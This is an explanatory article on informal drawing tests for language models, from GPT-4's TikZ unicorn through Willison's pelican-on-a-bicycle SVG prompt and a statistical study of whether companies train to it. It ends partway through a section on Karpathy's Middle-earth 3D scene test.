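# Karpathy's Middle-earth test as a successor to the pelican-on-a-bicycle test

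## Drawing tests for language models, 2023 to 2024

The Middle-earth test is an informal way of judging how well an AI model can build a three-dimensional scene by writing code. The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth* reported that on 1 August 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the opening paragraph of *The Lord of the Rings* and a budget of one million tokens, about $10, and asked for a 3D scene that runs in a web browser. He presented it as a step beyond asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, a much smaller request that people had been putting to new models since 2024. In his post, which Benzinga (2026) quoted, he wrote that "we're starting to leave the territory" where one would test a model with the pelican drawing.

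A large language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, including code, one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and companies charge for usage by the token. A model that only writes text can still produce a picture by writing a program that draws it. Two drawing languages matter for the early history of these tests. SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) describes a picture as a list of shapes with coordinates, and any web browser can display it. TikZ does a similar job inside LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use for their papers.

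### Drawing by coordinates

To draw a bicycle this way, a model needs information about what a bicycle looks like and must turn it into consistent numbers so that the parts join up. In the very simple SVG bicycle below, x increases from left to right and y from top to bottom, so a larger y is lower on the page.

```
<svg xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg" viewBox="0 0 200 120"
     fill="none" stroke="black">
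  <!-- rear wheel, front wheel -->
  <circle cx="50" cy="80" r="25"/>
  <circle cx="150" cy="80" r="25"/>
  <!-- frame -->
  <path d="M50 80 L80 40 L135 40 L95 80 Z"/>
  <!-- seat tube and front fork -->
  <path d="M80 40 L95 80 M135 40 L150 80"/>
  <!-- cranks and two pedals -->
  <path d="M95 68 L95 92 M90 68 L100 68 M90 92 L100 92"/>
</svg>
```

In a path, M moves the pen to a point, L draws a straight line to the next point, and Z closes the outline. The frame goes from the rear axle at (50, 80) up to the saddle at (80, 40), forward to the handlebars at (135, 40), down to the pedals at (95, 80) and back to the rear axle. The fork joins the handlebars to the front axle at (150, 80).

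If the frame started at (50, 40) instead of (50, 80), its rear corner would be 40 units higher. The wheel has a radius of 25, so its top edge is at y = 55, and the frame would end 15 units above the tyre with nothing holding the wheel on. The file would still be valid SVG, and the browser would draw it without an error. The rear axle's position appears in two places, as the centre of a circle and as the start of a path, and the format doesn't link them, so whoever writes the file has to keep them consistent. A model that writes the whole file in one go never sees the picture, so it can't see the gap that a person drawing with a pencil would notice at once.

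Adding a pelican means the model has to keep more coordinates consistent. The body has to sit at the saddle, and the bird's short legs have to reach pedals whose coordinates come from another line of code. Actual answers have the same form as the toy example. Simon Willison, who devised the pelican prompt, posted a transcript under the account simonw (2025) in which a DeepSeek model begins its bicycle frame with "M150 180 L200 120 L250 120 L350 180". This path goes up, across and down, and it makes a bicycle only if there are wheels centred at its two ends.

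Researchers at MIT studied this kind of drawing systematically in *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), to find out how much a model can learn about the visual world from text alone. They had the models draw in code because it is compact and models have already read a great deal of it, whereas the models of the time were poor at writing out pixel values. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Davinci, an older OpenAI model, in four drawing languages, on simple shapes, single objects and whole scenes. The models were surprisingly good at composing scenes from several objects and placing those objects correctly relative to each other. They did badly on textures, exact shapes and contact between surfaces, which is also where the bicycle above goes wrong. Every model also had trouble drawing digits.

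In their account, the quality of a drawing depends on how expressive the drawing language is, how well the model programs in it, and how well the model represents the object internally. So a model that draws a bad pelican may represent pelicans poorly, or it may represent them well but have poor control of SVG.

The same models could hardly read the kind of code they could write. Sharma and colleagues had people sketch objects and scenes, recorded the sketches as code, and asked the models to pick the right label from a list. Guessing would give 20%. GPT-4 scored 23% on objects and 21% on scenes, and the best result was 38%, by GPT-3.5 on scenes. That weakness has not lasted. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) describes an agent that redrew the images from 200 visual questions as SVG code. On academic and digital-world subjects, it answered more accurately from the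 code than from the original images. The set-ups differ considerably, since the agent read its own redrawings and the older models read other people's sketches, but text-only models in 2024 were far from this level of performance.

### The GPT-4 unicorn

The tradition started with a drawing of a unicorn. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, had access to GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and a team led by Sébastien Bubeck spent months testing it. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said his team had tried mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis, but each time they worried that the answer might already be on the internet. One night he woke up, thought of his three-year-old daughter, who loves unicorns, and asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ.

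The version of GPT-4 that Bubeck tested drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing figures in mathematical papers. The picture was abstract and far from perfect, but it had a horn, a tail, legs and a head in sensible places. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, because people use the language for mathematical papers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had trained this version on text only, so it had presumably never seen a picture of a unicorn. Bubeck concluded that the model had grasped the concept of a unicorn. He thought earlier image-recognition systems had never grasped the concepts of cats and dogs.

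Bubeck also distrusted ordinary benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on, so its training data might have included the test questions. His example was BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from Google. Its files contained a code meant to help keep them out of training data, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck inferred that GPT-4 had been trained on all of BIG-bench. That goes further than the evidence, since one file would be enough to learn the code, but his worry was fair. Most of the old benchmarks were also too easy for GPT-4.

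*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the 155-page paper the team published in March 2023, argued that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete form of an AI with general, human-like abilities. The team gave GPT-4 the prompt "Draw a unicorn in TikZ" three times over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings grew more sophisticated. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a variation in which the team deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again. GPT-4 put the horn back, which is better evidence than the original drawing because the model had to work out from a list of coordinates which shape was the head.

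Critics objected to the paper as a whole more than to the unicorn. Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent sceptic of such models, called it a press release "masquerading as science". He mainly argued that a claim about general intelligence cannot be seriously scrutinised while the training data is secret, an objection that also applies to Bubeck's belief that no TikZ unicorn existed for GPT-4 to copy. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in Khaleej Times, said companies were using the research paper format for public relations, and noted that the paper's introduction acknowledges a subjective and informal approach. Outsiders could not rerun the experiments, because Microsoft had used an early version of GPT-4 that it said was more powerful than the public one. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, was milder, saying in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in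 ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena" and then makes over-the-top claims.

The little-known essay *Sparks of AGI dazzle computer scientists* objects that the Microsoft team never defined what the unicorn drawing was supposed to measure, put no number on the result, and did not test GPT-4 on comparable requests that were just as unlikely to be in its training data.

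Within months, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) ran something close to that missing check in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They took tasks that models did well and changed the conditions slightly to see whether the skill carried over. For drawing, they asked for the same objects upside down or rotated by 90 or 180 degrees, and did not allow the drawing language's built-in rotation command. In principle this is easy. Replacing every y with 120 − y and leaving every x unchanged turns the bicycle above upside down. To check that the model had understood the instruction, they also had it draw a straight line at the top of the picture, which should end up somewhere else after the flip.

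In the examples shown, GPT-4 drew the line correctly but made mistakes with the objects. The house and penguin often stayed upright, and the cake and unicorn were simplified or barely recognisable. GPT-3.5 had trouble producing code that would run, with only 62% of its programs valid for objects flipped upside down, compared with 99% for upright ones. If GPT-4 had a concept of a unicorn, much of its skill at drawing one depended on the usual pose.

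Wu and colleagues found that models mostly did better than chance under the changed conditions across eleven kinds of task, and that models strong on the normal version of a task tended to be strong on the altered one. They did not conclude that the models were merely reciting, and they describe reasoning and recitation as ends of a continuum. They also concede that people might do worse on unfamiliar versions if they had to hurry.

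Later research on models' internal activity gives Bubeck's side some support. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported a feature (a pattern of internal activity) that responds to eyes in faces made of typed characters, in SVG code, and in prose in several languages (quoted in Willison 2025). A model that had only memorised snippets of drawing code would have no obvious use for such a feature. But the researchers studied a later model, so their finding cannot establish what GPT-4 was doing in 2022.

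Others meanwhile adopted the unicorn as a recurring test. In April 2023 the programmer adamkdean (2023) launched *GPT Unicorn*, a website that prompted GPT-4 to draw a new unicorn every day, this time in SVG, and archived the results so visitors could follow the model's progress. Because the site published a new unicorn in code every day, nobody could still assume that the public internet contained none.

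### The pelican on a bicycle

On 25 October 2024 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, announced a test of his own. The whole prompt, as Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, gave it, was:

> Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle

Willison chose the subject because he likes pelicans. He was also fairly confident that there were no SVG files of pelicans on bicycles "(yet)" for models to have picked up in training, which, apart from the "(yet)", was Bubeck's reasoning about the unicorn. A pelican on a bicycle is also harder to draw than a unicorn. A unicorn is a single animal whose parts can be a little out of place without much harm, but a bicycle's parts have to connect, and a pelican has the wrong body for riding one, so the model has to invent a pose.

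Willison ran the prompt through 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He used a command-line tool he had written and a script that Anthropic's Claude helped him write. Several models came in pairs, so readers could compare an older version with a newer one or a small model with a larger one: two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini, and Llama 3.1 in two sizes.

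Most models were terrible at drawing a pelican on a bicycle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the better ones. Willison describes two circles joined by a triangle, a grey oval for a body, and a beak like "a yellow banana smile". Two legs dangle from the bottom of the bird. Willison (2024) seems to have judged some of the other models in the comments on his social media post, saying that both Llama models "did terribly" and that the tiny Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B won "for weird charm" with something that did not really look like a pelican. One reply came from someone who had been asking models to draw a deserted island.

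These results are now of historical interest only. Willison tried the prompt on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, at five levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. The best of its pelicans had a good frame, a nice pouch and legs on the correct side of the bicycle. His remaining complaints were odd little fingers on the handlebars and a pouch slightly out of line with the beak. At the highest level, the model used 128,000 tokens on reasoning and produced no picture.

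Willison called his prompt a benchmark, and most people who write about it do too. In the stricter sense, a benchmark also has a scoring rule, so that two people who run it on the same model get roughly the same number. The MIT study had such a rule. For each drawing, Sharma and colleagues used CLIP, a program that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, to rank the true caption against all the other captions in its category. A drawing scores 100% if its true caption ranks first, and drawings that have nothing to do with their captions should average 50%. The scores correlated strongly with human judgements, at 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

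The pelican test has no fixed standard for scoring a drawing. It is a vibe test, in which Willison judges the result by eye. Karpathy used it this way in February 2025, when he included the pelican in what he called "a quick vibe check" of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Willison (2025) was delighted and thought Grok's pelicans were pretty good, but he slightly preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Another viewer could have preferred Grok's, and there would be no way to show that either person was wrong.

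A scoring rule can miss faults that a person would spot immediately. A caption-matching program, for example, could give full marks to a bicycle with a loose rear wheel, as long as the picture looked more like a bicycle than like anything else on the list. Judging the drawings by eye works fairly well, and the test costs very little to repeat. But one drawing per model leaves a lot to luck, and a company could train its models on a prompt that never changes. Readers raised this suspicion so often that Willison (2025) eventually answered it in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*

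## Doubts about the pelican test, 2025 to July 2026

People who came to doubt the pelican test had two different complaints. Some thought the drawings no longer showed which models were better. This is called saturation, the point at which most leading models do so well on a test that it no longer distinguishes them. Others suspected AI companies of training to the test, or benchmaxxing, which means improving a model on a known test without a matching gain in general ability. Either can happen without the other. The leading models could all draw good pelicans without any company having trained for the test, and a company could train for it so badly that its model still drew poor ones. Both also differ from solving the task, which here means drawing a pelican that could plausibly ride the bicycle it sits on, since a test can stop separating the leading models while all of them still get it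 wrong.

By July 2026 Willison agreed that his pelicans no longer tracked the quality of models. He still doubted that companies, except perhaps Google, were training on them.

### When the pelicans still tracked the models

In June 2025 Willison gave a keynote at the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco. He had planned to review a year of language models but cut it to six months because so much had happened (Willison, 2025, *The last six months in LLMs, illustrated by pelicans on bicycles*). In the recording of the talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he said that he had counted 30 significant releases in those months and was beginning to lose trust in the leaderboards that rank them, so he used pelicans to tell the story.

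The drawings matched his opinion of the models fairly well. Amazon's cheap Nova models drew unimpressive pelicans. DeepSeek's V3, which he thought was probably the best freely available model when it came out at Christmas 2024, drew one that was amazing for the time. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed him overall, and its pelicans were bad too. But there were already exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B drew a poor pelican, though it had excited him as the first GPT-4-class model he could run on his laptop. OpenAI's o1-pro drew "a bit of a crap pelican" for 88 cents, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drew one of the best for about 4.5 cents.

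Willison had about 30 pelicans to compare, so he made 500 images that each showed two of them side by side, and had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, pick the better one and give a reason. He turned the results into Elo ratings, the chess system in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. The tournament cost 18 cents, and the Gemini Pro pelicans did well. This method gave the test a scoring rule, which it usually lacked, although Willison admitted that he should probably have paid for a better judge.

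A tournament like this can show which model draws the best pelican, but not whether that model is also the most useful. Willison relied on his own experience of using the models for that claim, and nobody seems to have calculated the correlation between pelican quality and usefulness.

### A harder pelican

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. In *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription*, Willison (2025) called its drawing "genuinely an excellent pelican" and said the bicycle frame was at least the correct shape. He wrote that his test was beginning to feel "a little bit too basic", so he created a second version, which required a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage, with visible feathers and the characteristic large pouch, clearly pedalling a bicycle with spokes and a correctly shaped frame.

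The longer prompt makes judging less subjective because a viewer can check several of its conditions, such as whether there are spokes. Unlike the short prompt, it also requires knowledge of what the California brown pelican looks like in the breeding season. Willison tried it on three models. GPT-5.1 produced a "dumpy little fellow" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not do quite as well. He complained that none of the drawings reflected that the bird isn't actually brown.

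Google's models improved quickly. On 12 February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think answered the short prompt with a pelican that Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, thought was the best he had seen so far. In response to the harder prompt, it drew a bird with an enormous, bright red, inflated throat pouch, and described the bird as looking like a mix between a pelican and a frigatebird. A week later Gemini 3.1 Pro drew a realistic brown pelican. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) quotes comments from the model's code that listed the breeding colours of the pouch and neck, including a chestnut nape.

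Willison had planned to use the harder prompt from then on, but it never replaced the original short prompt. The pelicans that changed his mind about the test in April and July 2026 all came from the short prompt.

### A laptop model beats Claude Opus 4.7

On 16 April 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, its latest commercial model. The Qwen model was small enough for Willison to run on his MacBook Pro in a 20.9-gigabyte quantized version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

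In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) preferred the drawing by Qwen, the smaller model, to the one by Opus. He noted that Qwen's bicycle frame was the correct shape and that its pelican had a "dorky looking pouch". Opus got the frame entirely wrong and drew the pelican looking behind itself. He gave Opus a second try at its highest thinking level, and it got the frame wrong in a different way.

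Willison wrote that until then, the quality of the pelicans had mostly tracked the models' general usefulness. He considered the October 2024 drawings junk and those of Gemini 3.1 Pro good enough to publish. Now, he wrote, "even that loose connection to utility has been broken". He very much doubted that a compressed Qwen model on a laptop was more powerful or useful than Opus 4.7.

One drawing from Qwen and two from Opus is a very small sample, but Opus got the frame wrong both times, so bad luck on a single try doesn't explain the result. A few weeks later Willison ran an experiment that works as a check on how well the test sorts weak models, described in *155 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, the archive of his results. He tested 21 quantized versions of one small IBM model, Granite 4.1 3B, ranging from 1.2 to 6.34 gigabytes. The less compressed versions should be at least as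 good as the more compressed ones, so the right order was more or less known in advance. The quality of the pelicans didn't follow that order. All of them were terrible, and among six that he showed together, the smallest version had drawn the best bicycle.

In a talk at the Python conference PyCon US in May 2026, Willison described a mismatch between pelican quality and model quality that predated the Qwen result. By his account, the title of best model passed in November 2025 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and finally Claude Opus 4.5. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, thought Gemini 3 had drawn the best pelican of the five, but that most practitioners would agree Opus 4.5 was the best model for the next couple of months. He added that the Qwen result mainly showed that the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful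 benchmark".

The same talk suggests why skill at drawing may have stopped predicting usefulness. OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 improving their models' code through reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for results a computer can check. The gains were largest when the models worked as coding agents, running programs and correcting their own mistakes. Little of this improvement would show in a cartoon that a model writes out in one attempt. Google, meanwhile, was advertising how well its models animated SVG. If companies focus on different skills, a test of one skill will stop predicting the others, even if no company cheats.

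Willison (2026) gave his fullest verdict in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, published on 16 July 2026, the day the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model. He wrote that for the first year there had been a surprising correlation between the quality of the pelicans and the quality of the models, but that the connection was now "mostly severed". GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had drawn a better pelican than either GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, yet Willison, who loved GLM, did not think it was as good a model as Fable. He advised readers not to use pelicans to compare models.

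Saturation only roughly describes this problem. On a saturated test, the leading models all score near the top. In April, Opus 4.7 and Qwen were easy to tell apart, but their order looked wrong. A harder test of the same subject can separate models that all score well, but it may not help when weaker models beat stronger ones. Willison's harder prompt has this limitation because it asks for a better drawing of the same thing.

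He still runs the test, mostly as a first look at a new model. His test of Kimi K3, for example, showed that the model used 13,241 tokens for reasoning before writing a 3,417-token answer, so one pelican cost 25 cents. Moonshot's system counted his short prompt as 95 tokens, while OpenAI's counts it as 10. Moonshot's system counted "hi" as 86 tokens, so he suspected that about 85 tokens of hidden instructions preceded everything he typed. The test also shows whether small models that run on a laptop can write valid SVG at all.

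Willison also thinks comparing releases within one family is still worthwhile, because the models have more in common. This worked well for Google in November 2026, when he ranked the pelicans from three Gemini 4 models in the same order as the models' regular prices, with Carbon first, then Neon, then Hydrogen. It worked less well for Z.ai. According to Willison's *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, a later version of the same archive, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 dropped the distinctive look of GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.4's pelican was "not great". It would be odd to conclude from this that Z.ai's models had got worse since the summer.

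### How a cheating company might get caught

The internet now has SVG drawings of pelicans on bicycles, partly thanks to Willison. By July 2026 his archive alone held 155 posts about the test. Companies train their models on huge collections of web pages, so the training data for recent models very probably includes some of these drawings.

Published pelicans in a model's training data may not even help it on the test, since most of them are bad, and their presence alone doesn't amount to training to the test. Simon Willison argued in November 2025 that a model that learned from his collection would draw some very weird-looking pelicans. Steve Cosman, a programmer, has since tried to poison the training data on purpose with a public collection whose first "Pelican Riding a Bicycle" is a picture of a bear on a snowboard. Willison approved, and remarked that most of his own examples count as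 poison too.

The more serious charge is that a company deliberately trained a model on the prompt. People at Google knew about the test. On 20 May 2025, a pelican on a bicycle appeared briefly in the keynote of Google I/O, the company's annual conference for developers. Willison (2025) identified its maker as Alexander Chen, who had written the code with Gemini's help and animated the bird with p5.js, a JavaScript drawing library. Because the animation was Chen's own project and not a model's unaided answer to the prompt, it doesn't show whether Google trained a model on the prompt. At the end of his June talk, Willison joked, "They're on to me," and said he would have to switch to something else, but he never did.

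His main reply to the suspicion was that a cheating company would get caught. If a model ever drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would test it on other creatures riding other vehicles, and if those drawings were notably worse, the cheating would be obvious. He also pointed out in November 2025 that the best pelicans still looked "laughably awful", so any secret training was not working well. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who could speak only for his own company, had denied it outright: "we do not hill climb on svg art". Hill climbing means making small changes one at a time and keeping those that raise a score.

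Willison's argument depends on the cheating being narrow. His checks would expose a company that trained its model only on pelicans and bicycles, but a model trained on many animals and vehicles would pass them all. Google openly showed something similar three months later, when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and advertised the model's improved SVG animation. Jeff Dean, who helps lead the Gemini project, posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle doing skateboard tricks and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine.

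Willison gave the Gemini team "top marks" for showing what the new model could do that the old one couldn't. In May he conceded that the AI companies might have been paying attention to the test after all, and in July he thought there was a chance that Google had optimized Gemini to draw any animal on any vehicle. He repeated that if the other companies were training for the test, he would expect much better pelicans. That argument was getting weaker, since by then even a model on his laptop could draw a good pelican.

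He did run spot checks. The Qwen result in April gave him "a little glint of suspicion", so he asked Qwen and Opus 4.7 for a flamingo on a unicycle, one of the secret backup prompts that lose their value once he publishes them. Qwen won again. Its flamingo wore sunglasses and a bow tie and appeared to be smoking, while Opus 4.7's was competent but slightly dull. This is weak evidence against the idea that Alibaba had trained the model on one prompt, because a flamingo on a unicycle is also a large bird on a pedal-powered machine, and some of the training might carry over.

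Two other checks in April used a prompt less like the original, a reader's suggestion of a North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter. GLM-5.1 drew both an excellent pelican and an excellent opossum, and captioned the opossum "Cruising the commonwealth since dusk". Qwen3.6-27B, a sibling of the model that had beaten Opus, drew only the pelican well. Willison called that pelican outstanding for a 16.8-gigabyte file, but he described the opossum picture as showing a grey cat-like creature on a futuristic motorcycle.

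Qwen's good pelican and bad opossum fit the pattern that Willison had said would expose a cheat. But opossums may simply be harder to draw than pelicans, or Qwen may have had an unlucky try. To choose between these explanations, somebody had to have models draw many combinations, several times each, and work out how hard each one is for models in general.

### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Dylan Castillo (2026) did this in July 2026 for about $80. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, worded almost exactly like Willison's. He included the flamingo and heron because they resemble pelicans, and the whale to be as different as possible. He expected the cat, raccoon and otter to be easy and the antelope hard.

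He gave each of the 48 prompts three times to four American models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5) and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max), for a total of 1,008 drawings. He requested the same reasoning effort from every model. If a model returned no usable SVG, he asked again, which he had to do only 11 times.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, rated the pictures one at a time. It scored the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action, each from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three scores to get the picture's overall score. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, recorded which way the animal faced and what else was in the scene.

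Castillo reasoned that if a company had trained a model on the test, the model should draw pelicans better than expected for that animal, bicycles better than expected for that vehicle, or pelicans on bicycles better than its skill at each would predict. He looked through the pictures himself and saw none of these signs. GLM-5.2's first pelican on a bicycle seemed slightly better to him than its other drawings, but he also thought a heron on a skateboard from the same batch was pretty cool.

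The plain rankings gave a similar result. Averaged over all seven models, the pelican came sixth of the eight animals, behind the cat, whale, raccoon, heron and antelope. The bicycle came fifth of the six vehicles, almost level with the plane. The plane came last partly because Castillo's word "plane" was ambiguous, and several models drew the animal standing on a flat surface. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

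Low rankings can't settle the matter, as Castillo acknowledged. A company could train hard on bicycles and still draw them worse than skateboards, because a skateboard has so few parts. So he fitted a regression, a formula that splits each score into several contributions and estimates their sizes from the data. In symbols it looks like this:

```
score = lab[i] + pair[a,v]
        + P × pelican[i] + B × bicycle[i]
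        + P × B × both[i] + error
```

Here i is the company, a is the animal and v is the vehicle. P is 1 if the animal is a pelican and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 if the vehicle is a bicycle and 0 otherwise. The term lab[i] is how well a company's model draws in general, and pair[a,v] is how well models in general draw that combination, which accounts for its difficulty. The other three terms, which could reveal training, measure how much better than the average company this one does on pelicans, on bicycles, and on the two together beyond its separate advantages on each. The error is whatever remains, such as luck.

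As an example with invented numbers, suppose the seven models average 3.2 for a pelican on a bicycle. One company's model scores 0.3 above average overall, a further 0.1 higher on pelicans, and 0.1 lower on bicycles. The formula predicts 3.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 3.5. If the model's pelicans on bicycles average 3.9, the remaining 0.4 is both[i], an advantage on this combination that isn't explained by how the model does overall, on pelicans, or on bicycles.

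In the real data, the pelican effects ran from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to significance. The bicycle effects ran from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The largest positive effect for the exact combination was +0.35, for GLM-5.2, whose drawing had stood out to Castillo. Its p-value was 0.12, so chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about one time in eight. No company's effect for the combination was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

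Only Gemini's bicycle effect was significant at the 0.05 threshold, with a p-value of 0.022. But Castillo had run 21 tests, three for each of seven companies, so about one false alarm was to be expected (21 × 0.05 = 1.05). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.002, and Gemini's p-value is well above that. The result also doesn't fit Willison's suspicion of training on all sorts of animals and vehicles, which should have raised Gemini's scores on everything and not on bicycles in particular. That is a reason not to give the result more weight, even for someone who already suspected Google.

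Castillo also examined the suspicion that models have memorized one particular picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination was unanimous, but facing right was common throughout the experiment. Across all combinations, 81% of the animals on bicycles and 78% of the pelicans faced right, as did 19 of the 21 herons on bicycles. If each pelican on a bicycle had the herons' 90% chance of facing right, all 21 would do so about one time in nine, and the experiment had 48 combinations in which a similar pattern could appear by chance. The scenery was no stronger evidence of memorization, because details also recurred in combinations that nobody supposes companies train on. Every flamingo on a boat had a sun in the picture, and 38% of the cats on bicycles had a basket.

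The study is much better evidence than anyone had before, but it could easily miss a modest amount of cheating. Castillo put the average uncertainty at about ±0.6 points, apparently referring to the pelican-bicycle effects, each of which rests on only three drawings per company. With that much uncertainty, a company's training would have to raise its score by roughly 0.85 points for the study to have a four in five chance of detecting the effect, and that is a large gain on a scale from 1 to 5.

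Castillo doesn't discuss another gap in his formula, which compares each company with the average of the seven. If all seven had trained on the prompt and gained equally, the gain would go into pair[a,v], the term for difficulty, and both[i] would be zero for everyone. The plain rankings give some evidence against a large shared gain. If the judge's score for a combination depended only on how good the animal and the vehicle usually are, the pelican on a bicycle would have to rank above the other five combinations of a pelican, flamingo or otter with a bicycle or plane. It could then come no lower than 43rd, and it came 42nd. This calculation is rough, because the animal and vehicle rankings use separate ratings, but it suggests that the companies shared at most a small boost on this one combination.

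A single judge produced every score, and Castillo didn't test whether it would give the same picture the same score twice. He wrote that if it can't judge drawings reliably, none of the numbers mean much. The judge is also from the same model family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models tested. A bias toward OpenAI's style would have a limited effect, because it would raise all of Terra's scores together and the formula would put the difference into lab[i].

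Castillo's choice of models also matters. He did not test Claude Fable 5 or the Qwen model that ran on Willison's laptop. Of the models whose pelicans had upset Willison's rankings, he tested only GLM-5.2, which came closest to showing an effect.

The experiment cannot detect what Castillo calls "SVGmaxxing", training a model to draw SVG pictures in general. Such a model would do better on all 48 combinations, just like a model that is simply good at drawing. He considers this the more plausible explanation and says that Google does it openly. It is hard to call this cheating, since people use SVG and benefit from a model that draws it well. But it would make the pelican test as unreliable as cheating would, because treating a good pelican as a sign of a good model assumes that the company did not work on drawing in particular. General SVG training would therefore explain how a lesser model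 could draw a better pelican than Claude Fable 5.

In a note also titled *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Willison (2026) called the study excellent and admitted that his own checks of other animals on other vehicles had been random and far less diligent.

### Bicycles with missing parts

The models in Castillo's experiment could not reliably draw a bicycle, despite claims that the test was exhausted. In two thirds of the bicycle pictures, the judge found that a wheel, the handlebars, the seat or the pedals were missing or disconnected, or that the frame did not reach both axles. Yet it gave only 5% of these bicycles one of the two lowest ratings, so nearly all of them still passed as bicycles. Sharma and colleagues had seen the same weakness in 2024.

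Models stronger than the ones Castillo tested also have trouble with the bicycle and the pelican. Opus 4.7 got the bicycle's frame wrong twice. In November 2026 Willison thought GLM-5.4's bicycle, which had an odd front post, didn't look as if it would steer. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Willison showed the model the pelican it had drawn, and it described a goose.

Willison's biggest objection, which he made in July, was that the pelican "doesn't touch at all on the thing that matters most" for current models, which is whether they can keep using tools reliably as a conversation grows longer. A model normally answers the pelican prompt in a single reply, so better drawings would not have resolved this objection.

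Robert Glaser had tried to change that in November 2025 by letting models render their SVG as an image, look at it, and revise it until they judged it good enough. Willison found Claude Opus 4.1's pelican, which took four rounds, the most interesting result. But most of the models kept the basic composition of their first attempt and only adjusted details. Willison had run a similar experiment a few months earlier and was surprised by how little it improved the drawings. Later models may make better use of a second look, but a single cartoon leaves them little to revise.

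## What Karpathy asked Claude Opus 5 to do in August 2026

Andrej Karpathy asked Claude Opus 5 to make a 3D animation of the opening of *The Lord of the Rings* with three.js, a JavaScript library for showing 3D scenes in a web browser. This gave Opus much more to look at and fix than a single cartoon does. It worked for about two hours and wrote about 5,500 lines of code. The result had a hobbit home that viewers recognised at once and a Bilbo Baggins who vanished and came back, but it also had windows hanging in the air.

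Karpathy helped found OpenAI, was head of AI at Tesla and then ran an education startup, Eureka Labs. According to The Decoder, he has worked on pre-training at Anthropic since May 2026, so he was testing his own employer's model. Pre-training is the first stage of making a language model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text.

### What the post said

Karpathy described the run in a post on X. Some reports date it to 1 August and others to 2 August, and both are correct, depending on the time zone. InternetUA's *Незграбно, але цікаво* (2026), a Ukrainian report, links to the post, whose ID number encodes the time of posting as 3 a.m. UTC on Sunday 2 August. That was 8 p.m. on Saturday in California. The Chinese outlet 新智元 had published an article about it by 2:56 p.m. on Sunday in Beijing, which was 11:56 p.m. on Saturday in California.

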